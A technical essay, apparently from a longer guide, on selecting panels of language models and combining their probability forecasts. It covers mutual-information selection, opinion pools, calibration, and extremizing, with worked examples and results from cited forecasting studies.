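Trying every combination is practical with five models, but 12 models can form 792 panels of five, and 38 can form more than 500,000. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) build the panel one model at a time using mutual information, which measures how much a model's answers reduce uncertainty about the right answer. When "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A model that is always right removes the whole bit, and one that guesses at random removes none.

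The method starts with the model that removes the most uncertainty. It then adds the model that would remove the most remaining uncertainty, given the answers of those already chosen, and repeats this step until the budget runs out.

Suppose models A and B are each right 80% of the time and always give the same answer, while C is right 70% of the time and errs independently of them. A removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty. Once A's answer is known, B adds nothing and C adds 0.08 bits. Choosing the two top scorers therefore gives A and B, while choosing by mutual information gives A and C. The extra information may not change the verdict. When A and C disagree, A is still more likely to be right, so the pair is right 80% of the time, just like A alone. But C does help show how much to trust A, which is right 90% of the time when C agrees and 63% when C disagrees.

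Turkmen and colleagues prove that taking the top scorers is best if the models err independently, so only correlation gives a reason to choose differently. To test selection by mutual information on correlated models, they turned 4,183 medical questions into 8,366 yes-or-no questions, used 80% of these to choose from 12 models, and tested the panels on the rest. The top-scorer rule started with four OpenAI models. Selection by mutual information started with two of those four, GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then added Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This five-model panel got 16.3% of the test questions wrong, compared with 17.0% for the five top scorers, a difference of about 12 errors per test set.

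A rule that penalized overlap without enough regard for accuracy worked less well. Its second pick was a small Llama model that was right only 66% of the time, and the group's error rate leveled off at around 17.3%.

The gain also depends on how the researchers combined the answers. For each pattern of votes, they chose the verdict that had most often been right when that pattern occurred in the first 80% of the cases. Five models can produce only 32 patterns of yes and no, but 12 can produce 4,096, and 6,700 cases are too few to reliably learn the best verdict for each. A panel chosen for this method isn't necessarily the best one for a majority vote.

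All of this requires labelled cases. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to choose models without them. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file compressor could shrink two models' responses together, correcting for the length of the responses and the mix of characters. Responses compress better together when they have more structure in common. On all ten benchmarks, pairs with less in common were less likely to give the same wrong answer, although the link was modest (an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning). Under majority vote, five-model panels chosen to have little in common by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than random panels of similar ability.

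Choosing models because they agree is riskier. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI agents act under risk, compared all ten possible trios from a pool of five judges on 243 samples. It preferred GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to another mixed-family trio, partly because they gave 13% more unanimous verdicts, which it classed as high-confidence. But judges that share a blind spot are also unanimous more often, so this criterion can favor the panels that most need checking.

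### One strong model or a panel

In a venture-forecasting tournament, most panels did worse than the best single model. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had 19 models predict which of 30 live Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and ranked the projects by number of wins. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual one, where 1 is a perfect match. Combining the top three models gave 0.69, and panels that included weaker models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini together reached 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

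The models in these panels had little independence from one another. Two of the top three were versions of GPT-5, and most versions ranked the projects very similarly. All the models also read the same summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 had written, so they all missed anything the summaries left out.

The comparison also gives the single model an unfair advantage, because nobody knew which one was best until the projects closed. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the tournament with 26 new projects, this time GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63. The fair comparison is between a panel and the model its builder would have picked beforehand.

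Choosing a panel after seeing the results can just as easily overstate its accuracy. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on medical questions. A vote of all 12 was right 88.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 88.3% of the time. The best four-model panel reached 89.4%, at 3.1 times the single model's price, but the researchers found it by checking every possible panel against the answers.

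When models differ widely in accuracy, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best of them. Chen tried all 455 trios from the pool of 15 models, and on average the majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. If a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two that are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time even when all their errors are independent. If the weaker two tend to be wrong together, as *RAL2M* (2026) warns, they outvote the strong model more often. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

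For scores and probabilities, one can calculate how large a gap is too large. Suppose two models' errors average zero and correlate at r, and the weaker model's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) is g times the stronger model's. The plain average of the two beats the stronger model alone when

g < √(r² + 3) − r

If two models' errors are independent, an equal-weight average of their answers beats the stronger model alone as long as the weaker model's typical error is less than 73% larger. That limit falls to 38% when the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.4, and to 11% when r is 0.8. Weights fitted to past performance allow a larger gap. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) found that, with such weights, a pair of weaker forecasters can sometimes match a stronger one.

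A single model is the better choice when it has stayed clearly ahead of the others on labelled cases like the ones to come. A panel is better when several models are about equally good and their errors overlap only partly, or when the leader keeps changing. Cost can decide a close case, since asking all 12 models in *From Small to Large* cost 10.2 times as much as asking the best one. The paper suggests consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain, which saves money but leaves the first model's confident mistakes unchecked.

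## Choosing a formula for pooling probabilities

The simplest way to combine the models' probabilities is with a fixed formula, called an opinion pool. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, classified the formulas that statisticians had proposed, and philosophers have since argued about when each is justified. Four of these formulas matter most for a panel of AI models.

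The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The log-odds pool takes the same weighted average of the log odds, then converts the result back to a probability:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

When a question has more than two possible answers, the equivalent is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities for each answer, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. This is usually called the logarithmic or geometric pool.

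The median is the middle forecast when they are sorted by size. The multiplicative pool starts from the odds before anyone saw any evidence, o₀, and multiplies them by the factor by which each forecaster has moved away from them:

odds = o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) × … × (oₙ/o₀)

If the starting point is 50%, o₀ is 1 and the multiplicative pool's odds are the product of the individual odds. For forecasts of 60%, 80% and 90% with equal weights, the linear pool gives 76.7%, the log-odds pool 79.1%, the median 80% and the multiplicative pool 98.2%.

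### What each formula assumes about the evidence

The first three answers are close together and the fourth is far away because the multiplicative pool adds up the forecasters' evidence, while the others give some kind of middle value. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows the difference with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts have each seen one practice flip come up heads, which raises their forecast of heads on tomorrow's flip from 1/2 to 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is still 2/3, which is what the linear and log-odds pools give. If they saw different flips, the right forecast is 3/4, because there have been two heads.

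The multiplicative pool gives 4/5 in both cases. That is too high even when the experts saw different flips, because both flips are evidence about the coin's hidden bias. The formula is exactly right only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is known.

Medical tests can meet that condition. In another of Neyman's examples, 0.1% of people have a disease, and a test is ten times as likely to be positive for someone who has it as for someone who doesn't. One positive result raises the chance of disease to about 1%. Suppose two models each know about a different positive test, and the tests err independently. The multiplicative pool gives the correct 9.1%, while the two averages and the median stay at 1%. But multiplying the two models' odds as if both had started from 50% rather than 0.1% gives 0.01%, so two positive tests would make the disease look less likely than it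 is in the general population.

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) favor the geometric pool when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently, and the multiplicative pool when everyone's information is private apart from some common background. Neither formula is justified when only some members of the group share a piece of information, or when the private information is correlated. In those cases, the right formula depends on who knows what.

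Language models on a panel are usually much closer to having the same evidence than to having independent evidence, because they were trained on much of the same text. If five models each give 80% because of one article, the multiplicative pool counts the article five times and gives 99.9%. Extremizing is a compromise between averaging evidence and adding it, since it moves the pooled forecast only part of the way toward the multiplicative result.

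The linear pool is the best estimate in at least one situation. Suppose one of the five models has the right probability, each is equally likely to be that one, and we can't tell from the forecasts which it is. The chance of the event is then the plain average of the five forecasts. This is an exception to Dietrich and List's view that the linear pool can be justified as a fair compromise but not as the best estimate.

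The median makes most sense when all the models have the same evidence and a minority have badly misread it. But it can jump when a single model changes its answer. If three models say 2% and two say 60%, the median is 2%, and if one of the three switches to 60%, the median becomes 60%. The linear pool moves only from 25.2% to 36.8%. Medians also don't always add up to 100%. Three models that divide three outcomes as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60 have a median of 30% for every outcome, for a total of 90%.

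### Merging outcomes and updating on news

The pooled probability of rain shouldn't depend on whether a question lists "heavy rain" and "light rain" separately or just says "rain". The linear pool meets this requirement because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but the geometric pool can give different answers. In an example from *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025), two forecasters agree that there is a 50% chance of no rain. One splits the rest into 1/6 for heavy rain and 1/3 for light rain, and the other does the opposite. The geometric pool gives a 50% chance of no rain if we merge the two kinds of rain first, and 51.5% if we keep them separate. When forecasters disagree about an outcome, the geometric mean of their probabilities is lower than the ordinary average. Both kinds of rain therefore lose some probability, and rescaling the total to 100% gives part of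 it to "no rain".

The discrepancy is small, but it means a panel's forecast for one candidate can depend on how finely the question divides the others. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each outcome doesn't help, because the log-odds pool would then give 24% for heavy rain, 24% for light rain and 50% for no rain, which adds up to 98%.

The log-odds pool handles new evidence better because its result is the same whether the builder updates before or after pooling. Suppose two models put an event at 20% and 80%, and then a report appears that had an 80% chance of appearing if the event is going to happen and a 20% chance if it is not. The builder could pool the forecasts and then update the result, or give the report to both models and pool their new forecasts. With the log-odds pool, both methods give 80%. With the linear pool, pooling first gives 80%, but updating first gives 72%,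 the average of the models' new forecasts of 50% and 94%.

Common evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log odds (here ln 4, or 1.39), so it adds that amount to the average too. This property is called external Bayesianity. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, only the logarithmic pool has it.

Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that everyone should want this property. They imagine two equally expert people at a racetrack forecasting whether a horse will win today. One thinks the horse probably won yesterday, and the other thinks it probably lost. They then read in a newspaper that it won. The first person's forecast was better, so it seems reasonable to give that person more weight afterward, but the log-odds pool keeps the weights fixed. A 1968 theorem of Raiffa's shows that the linear pool becomes consistent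 if we multiply each old weight by the probability that the forecaster gave to the news, then rescale the weights. In the example with the report, the model that said 80% had given the report a 68% chance of appearing, and the other had given it 32%. Using those as the weights brings the linear pool to 80% by both routes.

No formula has all the properties people have asked for. Suppose the pooled chance of an outcome must depend only on the chances the members give that outcome, and the pool must keep any forecast on which they all agree. The pooled chance of rain then has to equal the pooled chance of heavy rain plus that of light rain, whatever chances the members give, and only a weighted average guarantees this. But a weighted average is externally Bayesian only if one member gets all the weight.

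This result holds only when there are at least three possible outcomes. For a single yes-or-no question, the log-odds pool has all three properties, so the theorem is no reason to avoid it there.

Elkin and Pettigrew also consider reporting a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The only method they discuss that meets all their requirements, suitably extended to sets, is to report the members' forecasts unchanged, which amounts to not pooling them. This shows the disagreement, but someone who must act on a single probability still has to choose one.

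### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that if two perfectly calibrated forecasters give different forecasts, no weighted average that uses both is calibrated.

Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two models each forecast either 80% or 20%. Each model is calibrated and is on the correct side of 50% in 80% of cases, and their errors are independent. When both forecast 80%, the average is 80%, but the event happens 94% of the time. When both forecast 20%, the average is 20%, but the event happens 6% of the time. When they disagree, the average is 50%, which is correct.

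This isn't peculiar to the example. For any calibrated forecast, the covariance between forecast and outcome equals the variance of the forecast. Averaging two calibrated forecasts gives a covariance that is the average of their two variances. The variance of the averaged forecast is smaller than that, because the forecasts partly cancel whenever they differ. The outcomes therefore vary more strongly with the averaged forecast than they should. With equal weights, if the average forecast rises by one percentage point, the best straight-line prediction of how often the event happens rises by

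1 + (variance of the difference between the two forecasts) ÷ (4 × variance of their average)

points. In the example this is 1.47, so an average that is 30 points above 50% should have been 44 points above it. If the models always gave the same forecast, the second term would be zero and there would be nothing to correct.

The theorem assumes that the members are calibrated. If they are overconfident, the underconfidence that averaging introduces offsets some of this, and the linear pool may be better calibrated than any of them.

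### A lone dissenter

Suppose four models put the chance of an event at 2% and a fifth says 60%. The formulas give very different answers:

| Pool (equal weights) | Pooled forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 13.6% | 0.746 | 0.018 |
| Log-odds | 4.6% | 0.910 | 0.002 |
| Median | 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 |
| Multiplicative, from 50% | 0.00003% | 1.000 | 0.000 |

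The multiplicative pool makes sense here only if the four models reached 2% from separate evidence. The choice among the other three formulas depends on why the fifth model disagrees.

The 60% might be noise. The model may have misread the question, mixed up yes and no, or produced an unusual answer by chance. Asking it again is an easy test, since a random slip often disappears on the second try, though a habitual mistake won't. If the 60% is noise, the median is the best of the three formulas because it doesn't depend on how far the dissenter is from the others.

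But the fifth model may be the only one without the blind spot. Suppose the models are judging whether a post contains a threat, and the threat is in slang that only the fifth model has learned. The other four forecast 2% because they all make the same mistake. The median discards the only useful forecast, and the log-odds pool nearly does. Even the linear pool's 13.6% is far too low.

The five numbers alone don't show which case it is. The model's stated reason may help, especially if it points to something that can be checked. Labelled cases help more, because the builder can find past ones where one model gave a probability around 60% and the rest were near 2%, then count how often the event happened. On average, the pool closest to that frequency gets the best Brier score. The median is best if the event happened in less than about 3% of those cases, the log-odds pool between 3% and 9%,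 and the linear pool above 9%. Such cases may be scarce, though. In a set of 50, 3% is one or two events and 9% is four or five, so a few events can change which pool looks best.

A dissenting forecast can move the log-odds pool more than the linear pool or the median if it is extreme enough. If four models give 60% and the fifth gives 0.01%, the linear pool is 48% and the median is 60%, but the log-odds pool is 18%, because 0.01% is much further from 50% in log odds than 60% is.

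Neyman defends this behavior with an example in which a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed 0.04% and the other two 49.98% each. A second expert does the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, and the geometric pool gives that bed about 94.6%, while the linear pool gives it 49.98%. The geometric pool does better here because each expert had good reason to nearly rule out one bed. If the first expert had looked under a different bed by mistake and the monster was under the first, the geometric pool would give the first bed 2.7%, while the linear pool would give it 25%.

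A single forecast of 0% drives the log-odds pool to 0%, unless another forecast is 100%, in which case the pool is undefined. Language models sometimes give forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, so a builder who uses the log-odds pool has to replace them with slightly less extreme values. The choice of replacement can change the result considerably. If four models give 50% and one gives 0%, replacing the zero with 1% gives a pooled forecast of 29%, while replacing it with 0.01% gives 14%.

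### The formulas on real forecasts

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested the fixed formulas on 15 language models. Ten ran on their developers' servers, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and five were small models that ran locally. The questions came from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction site, and each had at least 75 traders. Douven turned the questions into statements and asked each model to think briefly and give the probability that each statement was true, without searching the web.

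For the main comparison, Douven used 94 statements whose outcomes became known after every model's training data ended, so that no model could have memorized the answers. Of these, 44 turned out true and 50 false. The Brier scores were:

| Pool | All 15 models | Ten server models | Five local models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (plain average) | 0.313 | 0.312 | 0.340 |
| Median | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.354 |
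| Log-odds | worse than the median | 0.360 | 0.378 |

The linear pool did best in every column and the log-odds pool did worst. But someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25 and beaten all of them. (Aggregators that Douven fitted to earlier questions did much better than the linear pool.)

These scores reflect confidence more than knowledge. If we pick one true and one false statement at random, the average of all 15 models gave the true one the higher probability 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. When forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes and about half the events happen, the Brier score is roughly 0.25 plus the average squared distance of the forecasts from 50%. A score of 0.313 therefore matches forecasting 25% or 75% at random, and the server models' log-odds score of 0.360 matches forecasting about 17% or 83% at random. The log-odds pool was probably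 as uninformative as the linear one. If so, it scored worse mainly because its guesses were more confident.

Averaging log odds works badly when models are overconfident because it gives the most influence to the most extreme forecasts. Suppose three models give probabilities of 99%, 60% and 40%. The linear pool is 66% and the log-odds pool is 82%. If the first model's forecast rises to 99.9%, the linear pool rises by 0.3 points and the log-odds pool by almost 9. The larger rise is appropriate if events the model forecasts at 99.9% happen 999 times out of 1,000. But if events that receive the original three forecasts happen half the time, the average Brier score is 0.277 for the linear pool and 0.354 for the log-odds pool (lower is better).

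Results for human forecasters point the other way. According to Neyman, logarithmic pooling has typically beaten linear pooling on real-world data. Douven's result doesn't contradict this, since the models had no recent information and still gave confident answers. A panel that can search for news might have enough information to justify its confidence, in which case the log-odds pool could do better. Ninety-four questions is also a small sample for comparing formulas.

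The choice between the two averages therefore depends mostly on whether the models' extreme forecasts are reliable. A builder can check this on labelled cases by counting how often events happen when a model gives them a probability of 95% or more. If they nearly always happen, the log-odds pool makes good use of those forecasts. If they happen only 70% of the time, or there are too few cases to tell, the linear pool is safer.

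## Deciding whether to extremize

Averages of calibrated forecasts tend to be too cautious. The usual remedy is extremizing, which pushes the pooled probability further from a starting point, usually 50%. The standard formula turns a pooled probability p into

pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This is the same as multiplying the log odds by a. With a = 2.5, 70% becomes 89%, 30% becomes 11% and 50% stays at 50%. If a is below 1, the formula pulls forecasts toward 50%. For the log-odds pool of n models, a multiplier of 1 changes nothing and a multiplier of n gives the multiplicative pool. Choosing a multiplier therefore means deciding how far to treat the models' evidence as separate.

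### Why a pooled forecast can be too cautious

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) applied this formula to people's forecasts of international events and found that multipliers above 1 improved the Brier score. One of the two reasons is noise near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose the evidence supports 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, and two forecasters misjudge the odds by a factor of three in opposite directions. One says 96.4% and the other says 75%, so the average is 85.7%. The errors don't cancel in this average because there is less room above 90% than below it. A multiplier of 1.23 restores the 90%. The log-odds pool gives 90% without correction, and so does the median if there are enough forecasters.

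Their other reason is that forecasters allow for evidence they haven't seen. Someone whose reading points to 90% may say 70%, knowing there is more to read. Baron and colleagues don't consider this a bias, since holding back can make a person's own forecasts more accurate. But if each forecaster is missing something different, the group has more evidence than any member, and averaging doesn't remove the caution. In their model, each forecaster multiplies the log odds by some number c below 1, and a multiplier of 1/c undoes this. Going from 90% to 70% makes c 0.39, so the multiplier is 2.6. This kind of caution affects the median as much as the mean, so comparing the best multiplier for each shows roughly how much of the problem is noise.

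A language model can also be systematically underconfident, which has nothing to do with combining forecasts. If a model assigns 65% to events that happen 80% of the time, its log odds need a multiplier of 2.2 even when it is the only forecaster. Extremizing corrects this too, but the correction doesn't recover evidence lost in averaging.

Some forecasts should be made less extreme instead. Baron and colleagues later found data on which the best multiplier was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme. Some AI panels need the same correction. Li and colleagues' aggregator pulls high averages back toward 30%. The best multiplier for Douven's 15 models would have been close to zero, because their average forecast was no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones.

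The order of extremizing and averaging matters for a linear pool but not for a log-odds pool. With forecasts of 90%, 90% and 30% and a multiplier of 2, averaging first gives 70%, which extremizing raises to 84%. Extremizing first gives 98.8%, 98.8% and 15.5%, which average only 71% because the dissenting forecast has also moved further from the other two. Baron and colleagues found that extremizing first gave worse results.

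### How overlapping evidence changes the multiplier

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) works out how much to extremize when forecasters share some of their evidence. It models everything anyone could know about a question as a pool of tiny pieces of information, each counting for or against the event. The event happens if the pieces add up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the total of one part of the pool and gives the correct probability for someone who knows only that total. The ideal combined forecast is the one a person would make after seeing every piece that at least one forecaster had seen.

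Suppose each of N forecasters sees a share δ of the pool, any two of them have a proportion λ of their evidence in common, and together they have seen a share δ′. The multiplier that turns the average into the ideal forecast varies from question to question, but its median is

(N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)λ)) × √((1 − δ) ÷ (1 − δ′))

The multiplier applies on the probit scale, which is similar to log odds. The first part is the formula for the effective number of votes, with the overlap replacing the error correlation. The second part accounts for the group having less left to learn than any one member.

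When two forecasters each see 40% of the evidence, the median multiplier depends on how much of that evidence they share. It is 1, meaning no correction, if they see the same 40%, 1.63 if half of what each one sees is shared, and 3.46 if they share nothing.

The median is never below 1, and whenever it is above 1, a small push away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt. Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount of extremizing to rise with the number, expertise and diversity of the forecasters, and to fall when they collaborate, share resources or face harder problems. Panels of language models share a lot of training text and often the same search results, which suggests using a small multiplier.

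The result also assumes that every forecaster is calibrated and that the event had a 50% chance before anyone saw any evidence. A shared blind spot violates the first assumption. If five AI systems have learned the same falsehood, their forecasts are wrong in the same direction on every question that depends on it, and the result gives no reason to push those forecasts closer to 0% or 100%.

### Five models that all say 70%

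Suppose five models each put the chance of an event at 70%, which is log odds of 0.85, and the starting point was 50%. A share c of each model's log odds comes from evidence that all five have seen, and the rest comes from evidence that only that model has seen. If the separate pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is known, their log odds add up. The common evidence should count once and the private evidence five times, so the right multiplier is

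c + 5(1 − c)

This assumes that the common evidence is sound. If it is worthless, it should not count at all, and the multiplier is only 5(1 − c).

| Share from common evidence (c) | Multiplier if it is sound | Right answer if it is sound | Right answer if it is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 92.7% | 89.3% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 82.1% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 76.6% | 60.4% |
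| 1 | 1 | 70% | 50% |

The five forecasts are the same in every row, so you can't tell from them which answer is right. A builder who always uses a multiplier of 1.73, a popular choice, gets 81%. That is about right if the common evidence is sound and accounts for 82% of each model's log odds. If all the evidence is common and worthless, the right answer is 50%, and extremizing worsens the expected Brier score from 0.290 to 0.348. A forecast of 50% would score 0.250. If the common evidence is misleading, the right answer is below 50%, and no positive multiplier can produce it.

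Nobody knows c for a particular question, but a builder with labelled cases can estimate how strongly the models' log odds are correlated. Neyman derives the best way to combine forecasts when each forecaster has a normally distributed signal whose mean is positive if the event will happen and equally negative if it won't. If the signals are equally informative and every pair has the same correlation among cases with the same outcome, the best method is to multiply the average log odds by the effective number of votes, calculated from that correlation. For five models with a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is 1.19, which raises 70% to only 73%.

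This is far below the 1.8 in the table, even though 80% of a typical model's evidence comes from a common source in both cases, because private evidence tends to cancel out in an average while common evidence doesn't. When the average of five such models is well away from 50%, common evidence usually accounts for about 95% of its log odds, which gives 0.95 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.2. A builder who measures a correlation of 0.8 and uses it as c will therefore extremize too much.

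### Choosing the starting point

Extremizing away from 50% can push a forecast in the wrong direction. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so combining their evidence should raise the forecast. Multiplying the forecast's distance from 20% by 1.5, in log-odds, raises it to 36%, while doing the same with its distance from 50% lowers it to 22%.

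The difference is much larger for rare events. Suppose 1% of posts are harmful and a panel gives one post a 20% chance of being harmful. With a multiplier of 1.73, extremizing from 50% lowers this to 8%, while extremizing from 1% raises it to 72%. The choice of starting point could therefore decide whether anyone reviews the post. The 72% figure may still be wrong, since the same misleading word may have influenced all the models. But if the models do have separate evidence, extremizing should start from the 1% base rate rather than 50%.

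The right starting point is the probability the models would give without case-specific evidence. A historical frequency is often a reasonable estimate of this probability, provided the new questions resemble the old ones. For a one-off political event, different sets of past events can give very different frequencies, so the extremized forecast will depend on which set the builder picks.

### Where the multiplier of 1.73 comes from

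The figure of 1.73, or √3, comes from Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* They consider experts who estimate a quantity such as next year's economic growth. The person combining the estimates knows the prior, meaning the expected value before anyone has specific evidence, but doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps. The combined estimate is

prior + d × (average estimate − prior)

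where d is the extremizing factor. In their opening example, growth has historically averaged 3% and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The average forecast is 1.33%. For three experts the recommended d is 1.42, which gives a combined estimate of 0.64%.

No method can guarantee a useful result for every possible pattern of information. Suppose two experts each see a different hidden coin and have to estimate the probability that the coins match. Each can only say 50%. Together they know the answer, but no formula can recover it from two forecasts of 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases with a condition they call projective substitutes, a form of diminishing returns. For any two groups of experts, if both learn what some further expert knows, one group's guess of the other's estimate must not become less accurate on average.

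Under this condition, a method's worst-case performance is measured as a share of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the experts' information could achieve. With five experts, the plain average guarantees 33.6% of that improvement, and the extremized average guarantees 41.2%. No method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 36%.

The recommended factor is a compromise. If k experts have independent pieces of information that add up to the answer, the best factor is k. If they all have the same information, it is 1. For k experts, the theorem's factor is

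d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) ÷ (k² − k − 1)

It comes to 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 as the number grows.

The theorem's formula multiplies the average's distance from the prior, so the theorem doesn't justify multiplying log odds, measured from 50%, by √3. The formula works for economic growth but can give impossible values for probabilities. If five models average 90% and the prior is 50%, a factor of 1.53 gives 111%. Neyman and Roughgarden mention that other methods exist for extremizing probabilities and say that this isn't their setting. Near the middle of the scale, the two procedures give similar answers. An average of 70% becomes 81% with the theorem's formula and 79% if the same factor multiplies the log odds, but the proof covers only the first procedure.

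Using 50% as the prior adds another problem when such events usually happen more or less often than that. The theorem also assumes that each expert's estimate is correct given what that expert knows, so it doesn't cover cases where all the models have learned the same falsehood. Multiplying log odds by √3 is a rule of thumb, and the case for it depends on how well it works in tests.

### A correction for hedging

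Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, ran such a test on a forecasting system from a lab at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system runs one language model, OpenAI's o3, ten times on each question, and each run does its own searches. The researchers compared several corrections on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. The plain average of the ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140. The corrected scores were:

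| Correction | Multiplier fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Log-odds extremizing | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by a and adds a constant b; both are usually fitted to labelled cases. Isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never slopes downward. In the middle column, the researchers fitted each question's correction without using that question.

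With the fixed multiplier, Platt scaling improved the score by about 6%. Part of that gain may not come from the scaling, because the paper also gives 0.1076 as the score of its complete system, which includes a supervising model that can revise the average. Fitting on other data cut the gain roughly in half. All three fitted methods did worse when fitted this way, which suggests that the right correction depends on the questions.

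Platt scaling with b = 0 is the same as extremizing, as Alur and colleagues point out. Multiplying the log odds by a raises the odds p/(1 − p) to the power a, and converting back to a probability gives pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), the formula at the start of this section. The two fixed corrections in the table therefore use the same formula and multiplier, but one starts from the average probability and the other from the average log odds. Extremizing away from a base rate instead of 50% is the same as Platt scaling with b equal to (1 − a) times the log odds of the base rate, which is 0.69 in the rain example.

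Because the formulas are the same, you can't tell from a multiplier above 1 why the forecasts needed correcting. Alur and colleagues think the correction is needed because language models hedge, probably as a result of their training on human feedback. In one of their examples, o3 was asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-meter freestyle world record a month later. It calculated a chance above 99% that the record would survive any given week, but lowered its final forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. A multiplier of √3 turns 97% into 99.8%. Another example is less convincing. The model gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over the month, after estimating that it had risen in 61% of past months. The index did rise, but that doesn't show that 60% was too low.

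If hedging is the explanation, the gain from extremizing is not evidence that the ten runs had independent information, because a single run that hedges would benefit too. The runs searched separately, so they may have found some different articles, but judging by the scores, this mattered little. A single run scored 0.1182, so averaging improved the score by only 0.0042. Since the error of an average equals the average error minus the spread, the runs must typically have been only 6 or 7 percentage points from their mean. If each run had been calibrated and 40% of the events had happened (an assumed figure), their average would have needed to move only about 4% further from the base rate, far less than the correction that worked.

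A comparison with people also suggests that the best multiplier doesn't mainly measure how much separate evidence a group has. In hindsight, the best multiplier was 2.27 for the AI system and 1.72 for a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Different people probably have more separate evidence than ten runs of the same model, yet their multiplier was lower.

In this case extremizing removes a shared error. Every run is too close to 50%, and past outcomes show which way to correct it. But Alur and colleagues note that their corrections push a forecast further in the wrong direction when a shared blind spot has put the model on the wrong side of 50%.

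Other models may hedge less. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found no statistically clear gain from Platt scaling for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 ForecastBench questions. Preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5 showed small gains of 0.7 points when the model could see crowd forecasts and 1.5 points when it couldn't. On this scale, always saying 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Murphy also tried a multiplier that could only pull Gemini's forecasts toward 50%, with a stronger pull when the runs disagreed, and the best setting was no pull. A correction fitted to one model may therefore be useless or harmful after the builder switches to another.

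### Checking the multiplier on labelled cases

A builder can separate hedging from lost evidence by fitting the multiplier twice, once to each model's own forecasts and once to the pool. If ten copies of a model all say 65% about events that happen 80% of the time, the multiplier is 2.2 for each copy and 2.2 for the pool, so all of it is a correction for hedging. For the two calibrated models in the earlier example, where the event happens 94% of the time when both say 80%, each model's own multiplier is 1 but the pool's is 2. There, extremizing does recover evidence that averaging lost. (With a linear pool, part of the difference can also come from noise near the ends of the scale, so the log-odds pool gives a cleaner comparison.)

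To decide whether to move forecasts of 70% to 81%, the builder can count how often events happen when the pooled forecast is about 70%. The change improves the Brier score only if the true frequency is above about 76%, halfway between the two forecasts. Even 50 such cases are too few to distinguish them reliably, because one would expect 35 events if 70% is right and about 41 if 81% is right, and chance alone often moves the count by three or four. With fewer than 50 cases, or with cases from different models, a multiplier of 1 is safer.

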